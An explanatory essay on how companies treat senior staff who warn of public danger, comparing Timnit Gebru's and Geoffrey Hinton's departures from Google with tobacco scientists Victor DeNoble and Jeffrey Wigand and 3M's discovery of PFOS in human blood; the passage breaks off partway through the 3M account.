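# How Companies Respond When Their Own Senior Staff Warn of Danger to the Public

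## Warnings from senior staff and the ways a company can answer them

Companies that sell a hazardous product usually employ some of the people who know most about the hazard. Scientists at tobacco and chemical firms, engineers at aircraft and rocket makers, and researchers at social media companies have all warned their employers that a product could hurt the public. Employers have responded by issuing reassuring statements, by demoting or dismissing the people who warned them, and sometimes by changing the product. The same thing is now happening at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), where researchers and, unusually, some chief executives say that the technology could cause a catastrophe.

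A senior insider is a present or former employee whose post gave them expert authority over the hazard or direct access to top management. This definition excludes most employees. A junior engineer may see a danger just as clearly, but the company can plausibly say that nobody who mattered heard about it or that the engineer lacked the data. The company would find it harder to make either claim if the warning came from the head of a laboratory.

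### What counts as a warning

Near and Miceli wrote the most common definition of whistleblowing in 1985, and *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, repeats it. The definition covers members of an organization who disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone able to act. A safety warning can fit that definition but often doesn't, because the product may be legal, nobody may have behaved badly, and the harm may not have happened yet. The warning may also stay inside the company.

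A warning about danger is mostly a forecast. The evidence tends to be incomplete when it would be most useful, and an honest manager can look at it and disagree. A fraud report, by contrast, is a claim about something that has already happened. Documents can usually settle it, and the law defines what counts as an offense. In the United States, people who expose fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, put the total recovered under that law at more than $60 billion.

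Engineers also argue constantly about designs, and most of those arguments aren't safety warnings either. A disagreement is a safety warning if people outside the company would be hurt if the dissenter is right, even when the dispute looks routine. If the result would be a slower search engine or a blown budget, the company bears the loss, and the matter is an ordinary technical disagreement.

In a protest over values, staff object to what the product is for. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes how Google employees in 2018 pressed their leaders to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with machine learning. Both sides could have agreed on how well the software worked and still disagreed about the contract. In practice, the distinction between protests over values and safety warnings is not always clear. Jack Poulson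 resigned from Google the same year over Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, lists the case under "product safety risks", although Dragonfly would have done its harm by working as designed.

### Leaving or speaking up

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organization they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He had customers in mind. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits Freeman and Medoff (1984) with applying the theory to employees, and points out that people had been writing about employee voice for a century before that.

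Exit and voice interfere with each other. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of Hirschman's book, explains that the people who care most about quality would make the best critics but are also likely to leave first, so an easy exit drains an organization of the people who might have fixed it. In one of Hirschman's cases, the Nigerian railway customers who might have complained most switched to lorries instead. Loyalty slows this loss by keeping people in place long enough to argue. Hirschman also noticed that organizations with easy exits can resist internal democracy more easily, since management can say that anyone who dislikes the policy is free to go. This applies well to AI companies, because their senior researchers rarely have trouble finding another job.

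Senior staff still tend to begin inside the company, either going up the chain of command or using an internal reporting channel that bypasses it. Professional norms encourage this. The engineering code that Nader cites tells engineers to report safety violations to outside authorities if they find no recourse at work, which presumes they tried there first. EBSCO's overview of whistleblowing reports that experts generally advise starting internally, except when the danger is immediate. I think rank also matters in any hierarchy, since someone who can email the head of research has less reason to call a newspaper. Another reason to start inside is that the company has both the data that might settle the question and the power to fix the product.

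AIWI lists six named cases from AI and technology companies, and in four of them the person went to an internal channel first and to the press or a regulator later. AIWI collected only cases that became public, so the count can't show how often an internal warning is enough. Internal warnings do sometimes work. Google's Ethical AI team noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A team member spoke privately with an engineer on the product, more conversations followed, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions.

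### Messaging, marginalization and real change

Messaging is a response that consists of words or appearances and leaves the criticized conduct unchanged. A press statement, a reframing of the problem, or a committee without power can all be messaging. Outsiders can usually recognize it because the statement discusses the company's values but not the specific hazard, it gives no date or number that anyone could check later, and the product ships on the original schedule. A committee can be judged by whether it has the power to stop a launch.

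Marginalization is a response that reduces the warner's influence or credibility. Dismissal is the most visible form. A company can also leave someone off the invitation list, move them to another team, sue them, bind them with a secrecy agreement or attack their competence in public. Often the only outward sign is a new job title or a locked account. The term describes an effect and makes no claim about motive. Retaliation does: it means harm done to an employee *because* they raised a concern, and companies nearly always offer another reason. (How often whistleblowers suffer it is a separate empirical question.)

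Real change means that the company altered a product, schedule, budget or decision rule in the direction the staff member asked for, and that the change can be dated. The Smart Reply fix is an example. The direction matters as much as the date because a company can change a lot after a scandal without addressing the hazard, and may even tighten its rules against future critics.

One company can do all three, because its press office, personnel department and product teams can each respond differently to the same warning in the same month.

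Senior staff can be wrong about a danger, so "no change" is not a failing in itself. A company that examined a mistaken warning carefully and carried on did its job, and one that dropped every product some expert feared would have few products left. A company can be faulted if nobody with the authority to act looked at the evidence, or if the person who gave the warning never heard the reasons for the decision or had no chance to reply. Hindsight makes this hard to judge, because in most of the famous cases the harm occurred.

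Five questions make cases from different industries comparable:

1. What did the person warn of, and on what evidence?
2. Who in the company heard it?
3. What did the company do to the person?
4. What did the company do to the product?
5. How long did change take, and who forced it?

Answering the last question partly means looking for outside pressure, from a regulator, court, legislature, customer or public disaster, that gives the company more to lose by ignoring the warning than by acting on it.

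### Timnit Gebru and the language-model paper

Timnit Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru is a computer scientist known for research showing that face-analysis software worked badly on Black women, and her expertise made her a senior insider. The team mainly did research and had to persuade product groups to take its advice.

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and other Google colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict words. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), pointed to how fast the models were growing. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text; Switch-C, two years later, had 1.6 trillion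 and used 745 gigabytes. The paper argued that nobody could document data on that scale, so nobody could say what abuse or bias the models absorbed. It cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tons a year for an average person. It also warned that people read meaning into fluent machine text. It recommended weighing environmental and financial costs first, budgeting for documenting the data, and pursuing research that didn't depend on ever larger models.

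"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" surveyed earlier studies and reported no new experiments. It covered discrimination, misinformation and emissions, which are dangers far short of catastrophe. Gebru had written some years earlier, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world".

Many people at Google knew about the draft. Jeff Dean, the head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's downsides. When he heard about the paper in October, he replied that he would learn from reading it, according to Simonite. Then in late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her about a week to comply. Kacholia passed the objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read them aloud but not send them. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper handled its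 topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of the models to avoid the pitfalls.

Gebru wrote six pages in reply, then offered to take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process. By her account to Bloomberg, cited in Fortune (2020), she would otherwise resign and leave after a transition period. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because it made no difference. Kacholia replied the following night, December 2: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects."

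Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, and Gebru said she was fired, though they disagree less about what happened than about what to call it. Gebru had made a conditional offer to leave later, and Google refused the conditions and made her departure immediate. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation. Kacholia's email also criticized the mailing-list message as behavior unfit for a Google manager, which reads more like grounds for dismissal than part of an accepted resignation.

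Dean gave Google's side in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full beside Gebru's. He wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on making models efficient and less biased. The complaint about citations looks weak. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references and found that the draft did mention such work but argued that it fell short. Authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference accepted the paper. The complaint about the deadline is stronger, although Dean acknowledged in his email that someone at Google had approved the submission. Some colleagues also found Gebru's way of confronting people far outside the norm.

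Who decided to stop the paper, and why, remains unclear. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Others suspected a turf war with ethics teams closer to the product groups, and one employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Gebru's removal was marginalization under any of these explanations. Retaliation is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish the motive.

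A week later, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wrote to staff that Google had to accept responsibility for a prominent Black leader having "left Google unhappily". According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru replied that this was not an apology for what had happened to her. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network after she used a script to search her email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and it fired her on February 19. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports that Google said it fired Mitchell for removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that she lost her job for raising concerns about race and gender equity.

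That same week Google put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021), and closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit without disclosing the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that the company promised to tie vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, make it simpler to publish research, and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. Dean apologized for the handling of the case. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) quotes Gebru as saying that Google now planned to do "some of the things I presumably got fired asking for".

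She had a point about workplace diversity, and the pay rule counts as real change if Google carried it out. But conditions for research on AI's risks got worse. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained that company lawyers had toned down a later paper on language models. In May 2021, Google announced that such models would play a more central role in its search engine and voice assistant.

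AIWI counts the case among those that brought company-level change, crediting it with helping to establish Google's responsible-AI unit. That overstates its effect on the hazard Gebru wrote about, because none of the changes on Axios' list gave anyone new power to hold back a model. The changes took about eleven weeks. Google made them under pressure from angry employees, an open letter with 7,000 signatures and questions from nine Democrats in Congress, but no regulator or court required them. Some of the people best placed to keep arguing then left, much as Hirschman would have expected. David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, quit over Gebru's treatment, and Bengio went to Apple. The paper came out in March 2021 with no Google affiliation on it.

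### Geoffrey Hinton's resignation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had split his time between Google and the University of Toronto since 2013, when Google bought his start-up for $44 million. He was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, according to MIT Sloan. Hinton gave notice in the spring of 2023, spoke with Pichai, and went public in the *New York Times* on May 1. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* dates his notice to March, while SiliconANGLE (2023) implies April.

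Hinton warned that fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, that bad actors would misuse the technology, and that it could take away many jobs. He worried more about control. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying that companies should not scale the systems up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". His warning rested on expert judgment, not on a leaked test or internal document. He had once expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

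Hinton took care not to accuse Google. He tweeted that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to WHDH. In SiliconANGLE's slightly less favorable account, he said Google had been a "proper steward" until the previous year and that its race with Microsoft might now be impossible to stop. In Hirschman's terms, Hinton chose exit in order to exercise voice. Nobody appears to have silenced him, but he seems to have felt that a Google employee could not speak freely about the subject, which suggests that even well-treated senior staff may hold back until they leave.

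Dean answered for the company again. He praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs", thanked him for a decade of work, recalled that Google had been among the first companies to publish AI principles, and said it remained "committed to a responsible approach". This is messaging, since it contains nothing that anyone could later check. It is also hard to resent, since Hinton had just praised the company. But Dean did not address Hinton's one request, which was that the whole industry hold off on scaling AI until companies understood whether they could control it.

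Several things might explain why Dean disputed Gebru's paper but thanked Hinton, though two cases are too few to tell which of them mattered. Hinton was already leaving and hadn't criticized any Google product. Gebru's draft mentioned BERT more than a dozen times and would have gone to a conference under Google's name. Hinton also had a Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Gebru was a Black woman who had repeatedly challenged management over discrimination, and she believes this counted against her.

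Press reports of Hinton's departure mention no change to a Google product or schedule. Four weeks later, leaders of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, joined Hinton in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific commitments. In February 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, removed the passage in its AI principles that had ruled out applications likely to cause harm. No known evidence links the removal to Hinton, but it changed a rule for company decisions and loosened one of the commitments Dean had cited in reply to him.

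## How two tobacco companies treated their own research scientists

Scientists at tobacco companies could measure the hazard in a laboratory, in a product that tens of millions of Americans already used every day, whereas Hinton warned about machines that nobody had yet built. Victor DeNoble studied nicotine at Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, from 1980 to 1984. Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson, the third largest, from 1989 to 1993. Both companies let lawyers influence what their scientists could put on record, and both tried to keep the two men quiet after they left.

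### Victor DeNoble and the nicotine experiments

Philip Morris hired DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, for studying how nicotine changes behavior. He never became an executive, and even after a promotion in 1983 he ranked one step below the company's top scientists. But he was a senior insider, because he designed the company's animal experiments on nicotine and presented the results to its leaders. Much of this account comes from *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, which he gave under oath as a witness for the US government in a later case against the industry. Company memos and letters support parts of it, but his testimony is the only source for most of the conversations.

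The company wanted a substitute for nicotine. Nicotine rewards the brain, which keeps people smoking, but it also speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels. Company chemists made hundreds of slightly altered versions of the molecule, looking for one that kept the rewarding effect without affecting the heart. A cigarette containing it would be less dangerous and sell just as well. DeNoble's laboratory tested these variants on rats, and he says one of them, 2'-methylnicotine, looked promising on both counts.

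To judge the substitutes, he first needed a good test of whether rats find nicotine rewarding. He used a standard method called self-administration. The researchers ran a tube into a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other pumped in a dose of the drug. If the rat pressed the lever that delivered the drug more often and kept pressing it, the drug was a "reinforcer", meaning something an animal will work to get.

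Other scientists had tested whether rats would press a lever for nicotine, but they had used food to get the rats started, which made it hard to tell whether the animals were working for food or nicotine. DeNoble's group left out the food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats still pressed the lever, and they pressed it more often when the researchers cut the dose. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain did not work for nicotine. A drug that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body did not have this result, so the reward came from nicotine's effects in the brain.

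The experiment had limits, and DeNoble explained them to his managers at the time. Reinforcement is one sign of an addictive drug but doesn't prove addiction. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine (though alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats). In related experiments, rats developed tolerance, needing larger doses over time to show the same effects, but they behaved normally when the researchers took nicotine away. DeNoble's manager, James Charles, wrote that this last result was the "most important for PM and the industry". According to DeNoble, it was the only study anyone at the company encouraged him to publish.

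DeNoble's results amounted to a warning, although he did not ask Philip Morris to stop selling anything. The industry told the public that nicotine was not addictive, and its largest company now had evidence suggesting that it was.

Philip Morris kept the work secret from the start. Staff brought the animals in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years DeNoble's superiors forbade him to discuss the details with other company scientists. A March 1983 memo by Charles confirms that the company restricted much of his documentation "to the Director and Vice President level". DeNoble says that when he presented the research in New York in late 1982, the senior executive Ross Millhiser asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". A few months later, lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about half a year copying its records.

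Internally, Philip Morris was keen on the research. DeNoble's group found that acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, made nicotine more reinforcing. By his account, executives asked which ratio of the two worked best and discussed using that ratio in a product for South America. He doesn't know whether the company ever did.

In January 1983 the company let DeNoble submit the self-administration paper to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it and scheduled it for September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. That same month Patrick Sirridge, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote to a lawyer at Philip Morris about the nicotine research. *1980*, an online exhibit by the Medical University of South Carolina, quotes the letter. Sirridge pointed out that people often cite tolerance as a hallmark of addiction, and concluded that doing and publishing such research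 "clearly seems ill advised from a litigation point of view". He does not say in the quoted passages that the research was wrong. Tobacco companies defended themselves in court by arguing that smokers had made a free choice, and a jury might doubt that if it learned that a company's own scientists had found signs of addiction.

According to MUSC, the laboratory closed within days of this advice, but DeNoble gives a much later date, April 5, 1984. Before the closure, he says, Philip Morris's president toured the laboratory and asked if the results meant that nicotine was addictive, and a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told him to expand. Then Charles called him in, praised his work, and ordered him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble says the reason given was that his research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.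 The company offered him a much lower position, a cash settlement, or time on the payroll to look for other work, and he took the last.

DeNoble had also signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. In 1985 he asked permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. He presented some of the research at conferences in 1986 anyway. A company lawyer wrote to him twice, threatening unspecified action in the second letter, and he withdrew the self-administration paper again. No journal had published it by the time he testified for the government.

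### Jeffrey Wigand and the Vancouver minutes

Wigand was far more senior. He was a biochemist who had worked for medical companies. In January 1989, Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT), made him vice president for research and development. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) reports that Wigand had a staff of 243, a budget of more than $30 million and a salary of $300,000. He believed he would be developing a safer cigarette.

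The company sent Wigand early on to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the firm that had advised Philip Morris about DeNoble. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), he recalled that the firm's lawyers spent three days telling him that the science linking tobacco to disease was flawed.

In September 1989 BAT's senior scientists met in Vancouver to plan research, including work on safer cigarettes. Wigand says they all accepted that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused disease. He passed 12 pages of minutes to the company's president, Thomas Sandefur. According to Wigand, Sandefur then had J. Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer who had not attended, cut them to about two and a half pages. According to Brenner, Wells testified that the chief executive had assigned Wigand to revise the minutes.

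The minutes were cut, whoever did it. Smokers in Quebec later sued BAT's Canadian company, and their lawyers put 15-, 12- and 3-page versions of the minutes into evidence. *Day 92* (2012), a blogger's account of that trial, notes that the word "addiction" appears only in the longest. The shortest omits a decision to hold a meeting on biological testing, a subject Wigand cared about. He gave the likely reason in 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the CBS television interview that made him famous. If a company says it is working on a safer cigarette, it implies that its other cigarettes are unsafe.

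Wigand testified that BAT summoned the scientists to New York in January 1990 and told them that lawyers would review every report, note and discussion before it became a permanent record. He is the main source for that meeting, but other evidence is consistent with his account. BAT's chief scientist in Canada, Patrick Dunn, complained in writing about lawyers' control. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described an earlier memo in which Wells advised an executive to clear "deadwood" from the research files, box it for possible shipment to England, and make no notes about it. The "deadwood" included scientific reports on behavioral and biological studies. PBS, drawing on other internal papers, reports that lawyers decided who could know about which studies.

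Scott Appleton, a toxicologist at Brown & Williamson, defended the practice in court. The Minnesota Daily reports that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising on research reports, especially if they found the wording ambiguous. Any company facing lawsuits needs some advice of that kind, but the cuts to the Vancouver minutes removed whole subjects, which is hard to explain as clarifying ambiguous wording.

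### Coumarin and the dismissal

Wigand's last dispute with Sandefur was about coumarin, a sweet flavoring. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had banned it from food in 1954 because it harmed animals, and tobacco companies took it out of cigarettes in the late 1980s. Brown & Williamson kept it in pipe tobacco, whose ingredients the law did not require companies to disclose. In August 1992 Wigand received a draft report by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, that classified coumarin as a carcinogen.

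Wigand says that he urged Sandefur to remove coumarin at once, and that Sandefur refused because it would hurt sales and told him to keep looking for a substitute. Wigand then put his objections in a memo. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*, the company's lawyer, Gordon Smith, said that the company had used coumarin "in a manner that was entirely safe for humans" and no longer did. Documents obtained by 60 Minutes show coumarin in the pipe tobacco until at least 1992, so the company removed it between then and January 1996. Wigand had asked for this change, but no public evidence shows whether his memo caused it.

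Brown & Williamson fired Wigand on March 24, 1993, two months after announcing that Sandefur would become chief executive. Wigand blames the coumarin memo. The company told him that he communicated and performed poorly, and Smith later added that he had been untruthful and abusive to co-workers. His first three annual reviews were good. After he left, the personnel director signed a letter praising his technical work, though Smith said the two sides had negotiated its wording.

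The company probably fired Wigand in retaliation, but this is unproven, because its complaints about him began before the firing. Brenner found mentions of communication problems in his reviews after 1991, and an executive warned him about his behavior in the summer of 1992, around the time he received the coumarin report. Wigand also admitted that he tended to say whatever was on his mind. However, he had been arguing with Sandefur about safety for years, so a complaint about his manner could also have been a complaint about what he said.

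In September 1993 Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for telling another employee about his pay, and it stopped his severance and his family's health insurance. One of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive care. The company offered to drop the suit and restore the benefits if he signed a stricter, lifelong agreement not to discuss its internal workings unless one of its lawyers was present or had approved his words first. He signed. The alleged breach was trivial and the new agreement covered everything he knew, so the company evidently wanted his silence more than compensation. The AI company OpenAI later put departing employees' equity at stake to obtain a similar silence.

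### The 1994 hearings

In February 1994 the FDA began to examine whether it could regulate tobacco. Its investigators contacted DeNoble, who told them about his secrecy agreement. In March he met the staff of Henry Waxman, a California congressman whose subcommittee was conducting its own inquiry, and at the end of the month Waxman released the withdrawn rat study.

Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive and denied suppressing anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* quotes the company as saying that it had never sought an injunction against DeNoble and that he had five publications based on its nicotine research. The first denial is fair in a narrow sense, since DeNoble had said that reinforcement was not proof of addiction. The second is misleading, because Philip Morris did not need an injunction when its managers could order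 him to withdraw the paper and its lawyers could frighten him into withdrawing it again.

On April 14 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath before Waxman's subcommittee. Sandefur said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive," and the others also denied that it was. DeNoble testified two weeks later. Grand juries then investigated possible perjury, but the executives had testified about their beliefs, which are difficult to disprove, and prosecutors never charged any of them.

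Wigand watched the hearing at home and says it made up his mind. From May he secretly advised the FDA under the code name "Research", explaining cigarette chemistry and the documents the agency had acquired. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, he helped the agency get thousands of pages of evidence by the end of that summer.

Wigand also reported two anonymous telephone calls in April 1994 that threatened his daughters. He read the callers' words from his diary to 60 Minutes and said he did not know who the callers were. He testified that the calls came after he told Brown & Williamson, as his agreement required, that Congress had contacted him. In January 1996 someone left a written threat and a bullet in the family's mailbox. An FBI agent who had argued with Wigand called him a suspect, but Brenner found no evidence that he had sent the threat himself. Nobody has publicly tied any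 of the threats to the company, and the public evidence for the calls is mostly Wigand's own account.

### CBS and the 500-page dossier

Wigand recorded his interview with *60 Minutes* in August 1995. In September Ellen Kaden, the general counsel of CBS, warned that Brown & Williamson could sue for "tortious interference", which means persuading someone to break a contract. CBS dropped the interview. Wigand and The Independent say that Brown & Williamson had threatened to sue, but Brenner writes that nobody had. CBS also had business reasons to be careful, because it was negotiating a merger and its chairman's family controlled Lorillard, a tobacco company that was buying brands from Brown & Williamson. Whether or not Brown & Williamson threatened to sue, the confidentiality agreement was useful to it because lawyers could discuss a contract instead of cigarettes. In *Fighting Back*, Shepard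 (1996) describes other companies that attacked how journalists got a story rather than its content.

Brown & Williamson sued Wigand again, and a Kentucky court ordered him not to talk. A Mississippi court allowed him to testify anyway, and he did so in November in that state's lawsuit against the industry. The *Wall Street Journal* published the sealed testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview nine days later.

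By then the company had hired private investigators and a New York publicist, John Scanlon. The investigators produced a 500-page dossier accusing Wigand of shoplifting, spousal abuse, false insurance claims and lying on his résumé. It also covered a disputed dry-cleaning bill for $95.20 and a pocketknife he had sent back for repair. Someone on the company's side gave the dossier to the *Journal*, whose reporters checked the main claims. They found that many of the serious ones rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that some were false, including a claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Smith insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

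Some of the allegations against Wigand had a basis. Police had charged him over a bottle of liquor, though the case was dismissed, and his wife cited abuse when she filed for divorce. More relevant than either, he had contradicted himself under oath about fire-safe cigarettes. He explained that he had first testified under a secrecy agreement, and had since read Philip Morris research showing that such a cigarette was possible. *60 Minutes* had paid him $12,000 to analyze that research, and he later stayed at the homes of lawyers suing the industry, according to the West Virginia Record. These are good reasons to look for supporting evidence before relying on him. BAT's own papers support his account of what its scientists knew.

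### The documents and the 1998 settlement

Most of those papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who copied thousands of pages at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. Newspapers reported on them in 1994. The University of California put them online in July 1995, after the company failed to block their release in court. The papers showed that Brown & Williamson executives had known since 1963 that nicotine was addictive.

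Cigarette makers had never paid damages to a smoker, because they could always argue that the smoker had chosen to smoke. Mississippi avoided this defense in 1994 by suing over the state's own losses rather than the smokers'. It sought to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Other states filed similar suits, and Time quoted one industry lawyer who complained that the states had to prove only that the companies had sold cigarettes. Liggett, a smaller company, settled in March 1996. In June 1997 the attorneys general of 39 states were close to a $368 billion deal with the other companies. Wigand says the attorneys general refused to complete it until Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against him, which it did.

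That deal needed an act of Congress, which never passed. In November 1998 the four largest companies instead settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. Mississippi and three other states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. They also agreed to publish internal documents and shut down their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that smoking is addictive, about 17 years after DeNoble's experiments.

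PBS's *Jeffrey Wigand* calls his evidence one of the most important turning points in the Mississippi case. Richard Scruggs, a lead lawyer for the state, told Brenner that nothing would have happened without Wigand and Williams, though Scruggs had an interest in promoting his witness. The order of events suggests that Wigand played a smaller role, since the FDA inquiry, the first leaks and the Mississippi lawsuit all came before he said anything in public. Time also judged the documents more damning than any single witness.

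The states would probably have won a large settlement without either scientist, but it would have taken longer. DeNoble gave Congress a company study to weigh against the executives' denials. Wigand helped regulators understand the documents and could testify about the company as an insider. Both men got further with outsiders than with their employers. The settlement changed how companies sold cigarettes and what they had to disclose, but it did not require them to make cigarettes less addictive or less deadly, which both men had worked on.

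## 3M and the discovery of PFOS in human blood

In the late 1990s, scientists at 3M, the Minnesota company that makes Scotch tape and Post-it notes, tested human blood for PFOS, one of the company's industrial chemicals. They found it in almost everyone they tested, including people with no connection to 3M. Unlike smokers, these people did not know they were being exposed. Kris Hansen, a chemist, ran the blood tests. Rich Purdy, an ecotoxicologist (someone who studies how chemicals harm wildlife), warned that PFOS was building up in the food chain. 3M treated them less harshly than Brown & Williamson had treated Wigand. Managers assured Hansen that PFOS was harmless but took her off the research, and they talked Purdy out of resigning. In May 2000 the company announced that it would stop making PFOS.

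### What 3M knew by the end of the 1970s

Perfluorooctanesulfonic acid, or PFOS, is a chain of eight carbon atoms surrounded by fluorine atoms. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, and heat, water and bacteria do not easily break it, so PFOS persists in nature. It belongs to a family of thousands of compounds called PFAS, or "forever chemicals". 3M used PFOS and related compounds in Scotchgard stain repellent, grease-proof food packaging and firefighting foam. Many of the related compounds turn into PFOS in the body. PFOS sticks to proteins in the blood and liver, and a person needs about four years to get rid of half of it.

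Most of what is known about Hansen's case comes from ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found*, an investigation by Sharon Lerner. In the 1970s two academic scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, found a fluorine compound in human blood and asked 3M whether Scotchgard might be the source. Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, later told Hansen that his experiments had identified the compound as PFOS and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it.

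3M was also testing PFOS on animals. Half the rats fed about 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day died, and at higher doses all of them did. A daily dose of 4.5 milligrams per kilogram could kill a monkey within weeks. These doses were far larger than anyone would get from a treated carpet, but a 1979 internal report still called PFOS "certainly more toxic than anticipated".

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In spring 1978, a 3M committee considered whether the animal studies, or the buildup of these chemicals in workers' blood, met that standard. It decided they did not, according to the Star Tribune's *3M's support for PFAS could cost taxpayers billions of dollars* (2021). A month later, the same committee "urgently recommended" reducing workers'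 exposure. A company can reasonably protect its workers before it has proof of harm, but it is hard to see why evidence that called for urgent action in the factory did not also need to be reported to the EPA.

In 1979, 3M executives consulted Harold Hodge, a respected toxicologist. He told one of them to find out whether the chemicals were present in people, and said that if levels were high and widespread and the chemicals stayed in the body for a long time, "we could have a serious problem". The official meeting notes left out his remarks. 3M's production of these chemicals rose in the following years.

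### Kris Hansen's search for clean blood

Hansen joined 3M's environmental laboratory in 1996, soon after finishing her doctorate. She was 28 when her managers questioned her results, and she had no authority over the product and no regular access to executives, so she was not a senior insider. Her boss, Jim Johnson, was much closer. He retired as the second-highest-ranked scientist in his division.

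In 1997 Johnson asked Hansen whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. 3M had hired the laboratory to measure PFOS in factory workers' blood, and the laboratory had used Red Cross blood for comparison. The Red Cross blood should have contained no PFOS, but it seemed to contain some.

She tested blood with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their weight, and found what could be PFOS. She then added liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture into its parts before the machine weighs them, and the results left little doubt that it was PFOS. When she told Johnson, he said, "This changes everything," and shut his office door. Soon afterward he took early retirement.

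Hansen's new boss, Dale Bacon, suggested that she had made an error, and others that her equipment was dirty or that her syringes and test tubes had contaminated the blood. These were reasonable explanations at first, because a trace of PFOS in the laboratory could have caused a false positive. Hansen cleaned everything and got the same result. 3M bought three more mass spectrometers, and Bacon had her repeat the tests at the instrument manufacturer's site. She tested blood from hundreds of people, supplied by more than a dozen blood banks, and every sample contained PFOS.

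In 1998 Geary Olsen, a 3M epidemiologist, asked Hansen to test some vials without telling her what they were. When she reported PFOS, he told her the blood came from his horse, which wasn't exposed to the chemical through packaged food or treated carpets. He seems to have meant this as proof that her method was wrong. But she found that laboratory rats had more PFOS in their blood if they ate more fish meal, which suggested the chemical was spreading through the food chain.

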